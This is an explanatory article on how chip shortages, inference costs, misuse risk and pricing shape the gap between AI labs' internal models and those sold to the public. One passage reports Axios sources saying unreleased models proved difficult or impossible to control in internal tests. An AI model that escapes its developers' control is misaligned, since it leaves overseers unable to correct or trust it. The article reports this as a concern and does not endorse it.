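# Compute scarcity and the gap between AI labs' internal and public models

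## What separates the AI inside a lab from the AI the public can use?

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, use their models internally before selling them, and some models they never sell. Their staff can therefore use stronger AI than their customers can, and can usually run it for longer and in more copies at once. This gap drew wide attention in April 2026, when Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and said in the same document that it would not put the model on general sale. Part of the gap may come from a shortage of the expensive chips needed to run large models, since a lab without enough of them cannot serve everyone who wants to pay. Labs also hold models back because people might misuse them, because of how the models behave, and for more ordinary reasons.

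### Why one more user costs something

Training produces a model. Chips process enormous quantities of text and practice tasks and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until that output is good. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, and a lab that cannot use chips for one purpose soon uses them for another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example from August 2026, when the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips running Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%, and other classes of model took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

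Labs measure usage and set prices in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model that only vetted organisations can buy, lists prices from $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. An agent is a model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result, and chooses the next action, and it may go on like this for hours or start further agents to help. It therefore uses far more tokens than a short exchange with a chatbot.

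Once a company has written an ordinary program, another copy costs it almost nothing, so it welcomes every new customer. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in the May 2026 essay *Cut Off* that the most advanced AI is different, because serving more users takes so much compute that access becomes zero-sum. That is roughly right, though because of how inference works, it depends on how close the machines are to capacity.

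*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, works through the arithmetic of running Kimi K2.6, an openly downloadable model with about a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt at once and store the intermediate results in memory. In the second, decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for every token they must read the model's weights, some 500 gigabytes, from memory again. Reading the weights takes as long for one user as for hundreds, so operators batch users together and use each read to produce the next token for all of them.

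For B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, Epoch AI's idealised time in milliseconds is the larger of two quantities:

- 869 + 0.5B, the time to move data in and out of memory
- 1.5B, the time to do the calculations

A single user occupies the rack for about 0.87 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading weights. Serving 870 users together takes about 1.3 seconds, so each extra user up to that point adds very little time. Beyond about 870 users, the calculations become the bottleneck and the time rises in proportion to the number of users, so the lab must slow everyone down or find another rack. Leicht's description is therefore right only when the rack is full.

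Agents fill racks quickly because they tend to carry long prompts full of files and earlier results. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the turning point drops from about 870 users to 130. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates, the same chips produce about a fortieth as much output as at 8,000. Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's output by more than a third after checking its formula against real inference runs. These numbers don't apply directly to the leading labs' closed models, whose designs are not public, but the mechanism should still apply.

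### From the end of training to general sale

Anthropic documented Mythos Preview's path from training to use in unusual detail, so it is a useful example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a long report on its safety and capabilities, the company first trained it on text and other data (pretraining), then shaped it into an assistant (post-training). Early signs of strong capabilities worried Anthropic enough that it arranged, for the first time, a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026.

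Testing then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work, but not release it to the public. Anthropic attributes the decision "largely" to these hacking abilities, but says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it. Because the restriction was a matter of judgement, it is harder for outsiders to rule out that other considerations played a part.

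Mythos Preview illustrates three stages after training: internal deployment, restricted partner access, and a decision about general availability, meaning that almost any customer can buy access. A successor reached general availability in one of its two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the company released both forms, which share one set of weights, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, programs that screen for requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology and can pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Access can also shrink after release. Anthropic at one point listed Mythos 5 as unavailable, and later restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

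Writers disagree about what "internal deployment" should mean. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and applies the term to any model doing privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use the model. It calls models that outsiders cannot use "unreleased models". The wider definition seems preferable because a lab keeps using a model for its own research after it starts selling it, and the same questions about what the model is allowed to do there still apply.

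Internal use before release appears to be common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples, and notes that other models may only ever be used internally.

### Three kinds of gap

People who say that labs are "ahead" of the public may mean any of three things. The model gap is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and its best generally available one. The inference-budget gap is the difference in what insiders and outsiders achieve with the same model because insiders can run it far more. The deployment lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its general availability.

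Each can exist without the others. Take an invented lab, Alder, which sells a model called A to anyone in any quantity.

- In March Alder's staff start using B, which is cheaper to run than A but no more capable, and in June B goes on sale. There is a deployment lag of three months and no model gap.
- Suppose instead that Alder trains C, which is much stronger than A, and decides never to sell it. Now there is a model gap, but no deployment lag to measure, because C has no release date.
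- Or suppose Alder puts C on sale the same morning its staff get it, but limits each customer to an hour a day while the staff run a thousand copies around the clock. The model gap and the lag are both zero. The staff still get far more done, and that is an inference-budget gap.

Safeguards can open a gap in one subject and leave almost none in another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Anthropic reports broadly similar scores for the two where the classifiers don't intervene. On cybersecurity tasks, however, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 ends up answering.

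Usage by OpenAI's staff gives some idea of an insider's inference budget. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. Agents in the organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. At $600 a day, inference for one person comes to around $150,000 over a working year. A rich company could spend that much on a publicly available model if OpenAI had the capacity and set no cap, so these figures partly reflect willingness to spend. If some of the usage was of models that customers could not yet buy, the figures also combine the inference-budget gap with the model gap.

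A deployment lag matters more when progress is fast. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a three-month lag leaves the public with a model about 16% behind, but if it doubles every three months, the same lag leaves the public 50% behind. Patel (2026) makes this point about the coming years in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, and also expects the lag to lengthen. For comparison, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023, when a stronger model did much less to speed up development of the next one.

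The mid-2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties*, which is about safety researchers and auditors outside the labs, divides the gap differently, into five mechanisms: non-release, deployment lag, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and elicitation. Non-release and safeguards both produce a model gap, and cost and rate limits produce an inference-budget gap. Elicitation covers techniques, such as further training on a particular task, that insiders can use but outsiders often can't. It is hard to classify because the insider ends up with nearly a different model, but according to the post, this will probably matter little in practice.

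### What can open a gap

A lab faces compute scarcity when it cannot meet all the demand for its models at the prices it charges while also running the research it wants. It can raise prices, ration use through invitation lists, usage caps, waiting lists or closed sign-ups, or keep its most expensive model off the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had better models it could not offer because it lacked capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about three times as fast as the capacity to supply them.

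Anthropic cited misuse risk as its reason for restricting access to Mythos Preview. The skill that helps defenders find and repair security flaws also helps attackers exploit them, so a lab may give defenders access first. Restricted access suits this concern because the danger depends on who the user is.

Vetting customers does not remove doubts about a model's own behaviour. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom think the problem is fixable. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal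 doesn't make it safe". Patel makes the same objection much more forcefully, arguing that a lab that cannot trust a model with the public should be even less willing to let it build its successor. If such doubts were the main cause of the gap, labs would probably restrict their own use of these models too.

Governments can delay a release, ask for changes to it or interrupt it, as happened with Mythos 5. Their motives may differ from the lab's. Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency might want to know which software flaws a new model can find, and to use them, before everyone else can patch them.

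Labs also worry about rivals using distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor that can buy enough outputs can copy some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for the research. Leicht puts the developers who benefit from this, such as China's DeepSeek, six to nine months behind the leaders, which leaves a lab little time to earn back its costs. A lab can respond without withholding the model altogether. Fable 5's classifiers, for instance, also screen for distillation attempts.

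Product work would cause some deployment lag even at a lab with unlimited chips and no safety concerns. Patel lists classifiers to build, interfaces to design, secure arrangements to make with cloud companies, and communications and legal questions to settle. The model may also need extra training for things that customers want and the lab's researchers do not, such as designing presentations.

These causes often act together. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher predicted that labs would train a large base model and keep it internal, "not only because it's not economical but also because it risks distillation", while serving the public cheaper models distilled from it. An outsider could not tell from the result which reason was decisive. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs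 to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

Whether new data centres would narrow the gap between internal and public models depends on how much of it compute scarcity explains. If chips are the main constraint, new data centres and higher prices should bring the best models to market. If labs are holding models back for other reasons, new data centres might widen the gap by giving insiders more capacity to run models that nobody else can use. The effects would reach the public either way because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues, the models a lab uses in its own research today help determine which products exist later, and when.

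## Is there really a shortage of capacity to run AI models?

Epoch AI's warning of a compute crunch in May 2026 depends on estimates of how many tokens the world's chips could produce and how many tokens people want. The supply estimate is a fairly detailed engineering calculation, but the conclusion rests mostly on the demand estimate, which is much rougher.

### What the world's chips could produce

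To estimate supply, Epoch AI counted two recent kinds of Nvidia chip, the GB200 and the GB300, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. Epoch AI then estimated how many output tokens these racks would produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and every user received at least 35 tokens per second, about the slowest speed people find acceptable.

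The two terms of the formula given earlier, 1.5B milliseconds for calculation and 869 + 0.5B for moving data, follow from the hardware's specifications. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and each of those weights requires one multiplication and one addition. The model also has to calculate attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones. Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes a GB200 rack about 1 millisecond of calculation per user, and writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about half a millisecond more.

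Nearly all the data movement happens during decoding. At 576 terabytes per second, the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read the weights once, and it must do so for each of the answer's 1,000 tokens. Each time, it also reads every user's KV cache (the intermediate results stored during prefill), which is about 280 megabytes per user.

Prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, while decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data can reach the processors. This lets operators start on the next batch's prompts while the current batch waits for data. Because the two jobs overlap, the formula uses the larger of their times, not the sum. Operators can also generate several tokens per reading of the weights through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

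A full rack spends 1.5 milliseconds of calculation on each user and returns 1,000 tokens, so it should produce around 670,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives a slightly lower figure, and real racks do worse still. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests. K2.5 appears to share K2.6's design. The predictions fit best when they assumed that the chips reached 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Those assumptions lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack to about 400,000 output tokens per second. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest systems tested were much smaller than a full rack.

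For all the racks together, the results were:

| Prompt length | Kind of use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | general requests | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | typical coding by agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | long agent sessions | 500 million |

The longest prompt is only sixteen times as long as the shortest, but supply falls fortyfold, mostly because of attention. The work of passing a prompt through the weights grows in proportion to its length. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the length, or about 256 times for a prompt sixteen times as long. By Epoch AI's formulas, attention takes very roughly 0.3 of the 1 millisecond needed to read the short prompt. For the long prompt, it takes about 75 milliseconds, and the weights take 11. The output is 1,000 tokens in both cases, but the KV cache also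 grows sixteenfold, so with the long prompt the rack must fetch more than 4 gigabytes per user for every token it writes.

This probably overstates how much compute agents need. Epoch AI assumes that the rack processes every prompt from scratch, but an agent usually resends the same text at every step with the latest result added at the end. An operator can keep the KV cache from the previous step instead of recomputing it. SemiAnalysis runs the tests, and its *InferenceX Research* describes agents' traffic as having "near-total prefix reuse". When Epoch AI prices agents' usage elsewhere in the article, it assumes that 80% of their input comes from such a cache. Reuse adds overhead, since long conversations fill up the chips' fast memory and operators must then move caches to slower memory and back, as SemiAnalysis explains. Even so, capacity for long agent sessions is likely well above 500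 million tokens per second, though it's hard to tell by how much.

### What people want

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second, counting both tokens read and tokens written. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they wrote roughly 560 million tokens per second. That is about a tenth of the supply estimate for 25,000-token prompts and slightly more than the estimate for 128,000-token prompts. Two kinds of chip could therefore have handled all the world's traffic unless nearly all of it consisted of very long prompts.

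The case for a crunch is therefore about growth. Epoch AI expects supply to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the token counts from Google and from Exponential View have both been growing by a factor of about 10 a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. Demand would catch up in about two years if supply started at ten times demand, but in under five months if supply started at only one and a half times demand.

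Epoch AI also estimated demand from programmers, who use AI more intensively than almost anyone. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every programmer worldwide who uses AI daily used it at similar rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The comparison requires a measure of demand for large models at a fixed price, which none of these proxies provides. Tokens in a search summary from a small, cheap model count as much as tokens from the most expensive one. Apple's $300 is a ceiling on spending, and Apple and Meta are hardly typical employers. Prices also changed during the period, so some of the growth may be people buying more because it had become cheaper. Epoch AI admits most of this. It seems safe to say that demand was growing faster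 than supply in the spring of 2026, but the tenfold figure could be very wrong for the large models that labs have to ration.

### What changed by the autumn

Epoch AI's more recent estimates of growth in supply differ because they measure different things. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* counts the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total installed has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, but if quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the total must eventually slow to the same rate. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found much faster growth in the capacity to run agents, using an index that also takes account of memory and communication between chips, both of which matter a great deal for agents. Measured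 by computing power alone, capacity grew 2.6 times over the year Li studied.

Supply for agents has been growing faster than the 3.4 times a year that Epoch AI expected in May, but less than half as fast as demand, which has been growing tenfold. A single supplier can also add a lot of capacity at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because more of them were a powerful type, their total computing power doubled. The third-quarter shipments had more computing power than OpenAI is thought to have used at the end of 2025.

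It is less clear whether demand kept growing tenfold, but the labs' revenue is one indication. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late August. At that rate, revenue would grow more than sixfold in twelve months, and the number of tokens would have grown even faster if prices were falling.

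Anthropic's growth then slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's filing for its stock market listing that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, after a rise of 144% the quarter before. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculated that revenue barely grew from July to September. That fits reasonably well with the annual rate of $65 billion that You and Bye give for the end of July, which is $5.4 billion a month, compared with an average of $5.7 billion a month for the quarter.

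A lab without spare chips can't grow faster than its capacity, so flat revenue could result from a shortage. But Anthropic's compute bill rose by more than three quarters over the same period, which makes that less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' complaints about several of Anthropic's models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to pick up again. If Mowshowitz is right, customers mostly moved from one lab to another, and total demand for compute may have hardly changed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply in November.

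### The squeeze on individual labs

World totals can hide a shortage at a particular company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American labs at the end of 2025, including everything they used for research, training and inference:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
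| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the unit converts each lab's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak calculating speed. It leaves out memory bandwidth, so it only loosely indicates how many users a lab could serve. The ranges are wide because few labs publish figures. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The evidence for Anthropic comes partly from an internal memo by OpenAI, its main competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

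Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab running short of compute. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, by comparison, took a year to quadruple its computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even with record capital spending, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. To manage demand, Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, which a company with idle chips would have little reason to do.

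By May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent compute from a competitor. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may have included a large premium. OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and finished the year with nearly six times the capacity of Colossus 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic was also getting an unknown share of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's capacity grew during the year, but it suggests that Anthropic was paying a high price to get compute quickly.

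The price of renting an AI chip for an hour also rose, by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Buyers would normally expect it to fall, because chips have tended to become around 30% more cost-effective each year. Buyers were still paying a premium for quick delivery in the third quarter, when Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, including $5 billion on short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a news item from the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

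### Is a shortage only a price set too low?

A lab can eliminate any queue by raising its prices enough. If it has more customers than it can serve, the apparent shortage may simply be the result of mistakenly charging too little.

This argument has some merit, because the labs have not behaved like sellers who can charge whatever they want. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's launch price. If Anthropic had doubled its prices instead of cutting quotas, some customers would have left, and the rest would have faced fewer limits.

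Labs also have good reasons to keep prices below that level. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A customer who switches to OpenAI during a shortage may not come back when new chips arrive. Anthropic has also been offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year contracts, which prevent it from raising their prices whenever capacity is tight. And subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing for one more request, so the lab has to cap their usage whatever fee it charges.

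The objection is weakest for the chips themselves. Their rental price rose, and buyers still paid a premium to get them quickly. If the labs' low prices were the whole problem, serving customers would also be a poor business, but Anthropic told investors that it earned more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. In the third-quarter figures, this fell to about $1.70, after paying for research as well as for serving customers. A lab in that position has good reason to want more chips. Charging more for tokens would have changed who went without tokens in 2026, but would not have produced many more chips that year.

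The shortage of chips is real, but the length of the queue is partly the labs' choice. Even if a model is very expensive to run, a lab could offer it at a price that only a few customers would pay. Scarce chips alone therefore explain a very high price, or a small allowance per customer, more easily than they explain withholding a model.

### Why the labs don't buy more

The labs use a minority of the world's AI compute. The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI believes were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run openly downloadable models, generate images, and serve the cloud companies' other customers. If a lab can earn more from a chip than these users can, it should be able to outbid them.

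A lack of money does not seem to be stopping AI labs from getting more compute. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It can also get others to pay for the hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single Anthropic expansion, which the company announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this buys TPU systems, which a company set up for the purpose owns and leases to Anthropic for five years. The other $15.2 billion or so builds five data centres. Broadcom guarantees most of the TPU debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on a smaller portion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. Doubts about Anthropic's credit therefore added at most 2.75 percentage points to the interest rate, which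 is expensive, but lenders were still willing to lend.

This could change. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that capital spending by five big technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Blodget adds that interest rates were rising in October and that shares in chip rental companies such as CoreWeave were falling sharply.

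Contracts are more of an obstacle because they are risky. Labs get the best prices by committing years ahead. Anthropic has promised cloud companies at least $475 billion, and according to Kahn it will owe much of that even if its customers use very little. As of June, its own customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of services in the future. A lab that wrongly expects demand to triple could be ruined, so it is reasonable to order less than the most optimistic forecast would justify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this kind of caution in late 2025 and early 2026 and criticised competitors for taking excessive risks. The journalist Tae Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and will suffer for it. Given the quotas and the Colossus deal, his argument looks right for the first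 half of 2026. It is less clearly right after the third quarter's slowdown, with Anthropic's total commitments now at about $895 billion.

After a lab signs a deal for computing capacity, it still has to wait for that capacity to become available. As of 30 June, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The TPU systems in the $34.5 billion deal are to arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year. New data centres need grid connections, permits and construction crews, so Anthropic's partner Fluidstack is working with several developers in parallel. Another bottleneck, in chip production, is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. It accounted for 63% of AI chips' component costs by May 2026, up from 52% at the start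 of 2024.

One lab can avoid these delays by renting chips someone else has already installed, as Anthropic did with Colossus, but the industry as a whole can't. The share of the world's compute that the biggest labs could still rent from others is also shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

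The shortage could still turn into a surplus before then. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory shipments to estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using an efficient open one. If just a fifth of that compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. On recent trends, the leading developers' annualised revenue will be about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand accelerates or the data centres are delayed, prices will have to fall a long way or many of the chips will sit idle.

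## Why would a lab short of compute keep its best model to itself?

A lab's supply of chips is roughly fixed over a few months. Chips used for experiments can't serve customers at the same time, and chips serving the lab's largest model could instead serve a smaller model to many more customers. If money were all that mattered, a lab would sell its best model widely only when serving it earned at least as much per chip as serving a smaller model or doing research.

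### What a rack earns

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical lab, already sells a small model and has just trained a large one. A rack running the small model generates 400,000 tokens per second, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6. Alder charges $25 per million tokens. The large model costs five times as much to serve, so the same rack generates 80,000 tokens per second.

| Model on the rack | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens | Rack earns per second |
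|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400,000 | $25 | $10 |
| Large | 80,000 | $50 | $4 |
| Large | 80,000 | $125 | $10 |

At $50 the large model already looks expensive to customers, yet Alder loses $6 a second on every rack it moves over from the small one. To break even, Alder has to charge $125, which is the small model's price multiplied by the ratio of the serving costs. Customers may accept this more readily than the price suggests, because they care about the cost of finishing a task. If the large model needs half as many tokens, a task costs 2.5 times as much as it does on the small model, rather than five times. That could be a good deal for work the small model often gets wrong, but a bad one for summarising emails.

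Nobody outside the labs can do this calculation for a real closed model, because the labs don't publish throughputs, but a ratio of around five is plausible. Kimi K2.6 sells for $4 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for $30. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi's price roughly covers the cost of serving it, while about half of GPT-5.5's price is margin. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve as Kimi.

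The $10 a second, however, is far too high. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $2,100 a second. At $10 each, about 215 racks would earn that much, and Anthropic had the equivalent of several thousand. Real racks earn less because they spend much of their time on research or idle, and they often handle longer prompts and larger models. Only the comparison between uses of a rack applies to real labs.

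### Why staff come first

Research has no market price, so Alder has to guess what it is worth. If Alder expects one more rack used for research to add $15 a second to its future revenue, it must charge $187.50 per million tokens to earn as much by serving the large model on that rack.

Research can plausibly be worth that much. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the company's serving software, which cut serving costs by 20%. With that saving, a lab gets 25% more tokens from the same racks. If Alder had 100 racks serving the small model and could sell the extra tokens, the improvement would bring in $250 a second, while ten racks selling the large model at $50 would bring in $40 a second. OpenAI's engineers presumably deserve some of the credit, and a lab can't find savings like this every week, but the possibility gives a lab a reason to let its own engineers use a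 strong model first.

In Mowshowitz's reading of its listing prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable successors, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this will give such research more chips than this year's revenues would justify.

A lab can also afford to give a few thousand employees a model that would be far too expensive to give to millions of subscribers. Agent use at OpenAI is heavy, with a median of over $600 per person per day and a 90th percentile of over $7,000. The average might be $3,000, though that is a guess. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $750 million of inference over 250 working days, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and has been expanding quickly since.

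Experiments and training will probably compete with customers for many more chips than running the model internally will. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that a leading lab will devote 35% of its compute to research experiments and 20% to generating training data in 2027. In the same scenario, the lab could run about a million copies of a superhuman AI on only 6% of its compute by the end of that year. The forecast is dramatic, but the proportions make sense because AI researchers who think of more experiments need more chips to run them.

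Scarcity explains why staff get the large model first, but not why customers get none of it. The hundredth rack used for research is probably worth less to the lab than the first, and some customers would pay a lot. If customers willing to pay $187.50 or more wanted a total of 240,000 tokens per second, Alder could serve them with three racks and lose nothing. Scarcity alone would rule out every sale only if even the customer willing to pay the most valued the model less than the lab valued its least valuable research project.

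Launch costs make a lab more likely to refuse to sell the model at all. Classifiers, interfaces and contracts cost about the same for fifty customers as for fifty thousand, and sales from three racks may not cover them. A model with few users is also inefficient to run. By Epoch AI's idealised formula, a rack with only 100 users generates about 109,000 tokens per second, roughly a sixth of a full rack's output, so each token costs about six times as much. Alder could avoid most of this extra cost by serving customers from the same racks as its staff, so the argument is weak for a lab whose own agents keep the model busy.

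### Four ways to handle an expensive model

Alder could sell the large model at a high price. Epoch AI expects a compute crunch to work roughly like this, with the largest models going to the most productive uses, such as coding, and everyday users moving to smaller ones. Anyone with an important enough problem could still buy access, and the lab could use demand at that price to decide whether to order more chips.

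The lab could instead offer the large model at an ordinary price and cap its use, which would let many people try it but few rely on it. A subscriber paying $20 a month could have 800,000 tokens of the small model at $25 per million, or 160,000 tokens of the large one at its break-even price. The smaller allowance is around 120,000 words, which is plenty for asking questions, but an agent working on a big program might use it up in an afternoon.

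A lab can also limit access to its best model to a few partners. It then knows roughly how much capacity it will need, and can choose partners whose work is most valuable or whose feedback is most useful. Partner access doesn't have to be extremely expensive. Mythos 5.2, for example, starts at $40 per million output tokens.

The last option is distillation, which lets a lab sell some of the large model's ability without serving the large model. Suppose Alder's large model writes 100 billion tokens of examples for training the small one. This occupies one rack for about two weeks, which costs Alder $12.5 million in sales of the small model. If the improved small model then sells for $30 instead of $25, every rack serving it earns an extra $2 a second, and 100 racks make up the $12.5 million in about 17 hours. Training the small model also costs money, but selling the large model directly would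 be more profitable only at a very high price.

For customers with the hardest problems, a distilled model is a poor substitute for the large one, because it learns only some of what the large model can do. Distillation also makes the gap between internal and public models easy to miss from outside, since customers see a steady series of better and cheaper models but can't tell how much stronger the models used to train them were.

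General efficiency improvements don't necessarily make the large model worth selling. If better software lets every rack generate 25% more tokens, the small model earns $12.50 a second, and the large model still has to sell for $125 to match it. The large model becomes more competitive with research as a use of compute, since at $50 it earns $5 a second instead of $4. To become more competitive with the small model too, it needs either efficiency gains that favor it, such as those from chips with more memory, or a fall in the small model's price.

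### Why ration when the price could rise?

Rationing is expensive for the lab. Suppose customers want twice as many tokens at $25 as Alder can produce, and doubling the price would halve demand. At $50, Alder would sell everything it can make, with no queue, and each rack would earn $20 a second. If it keeps the price at $25 and caps use, it gives up half of that revenue.

A lab short of compute might keep its best model to itself instead of raising prices, partly because it fears losing customers for good and partly because many of them pay a flat monthly fee. But Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic could therefore have raised prices to reduce demand from the customers who provide most of its revenue.

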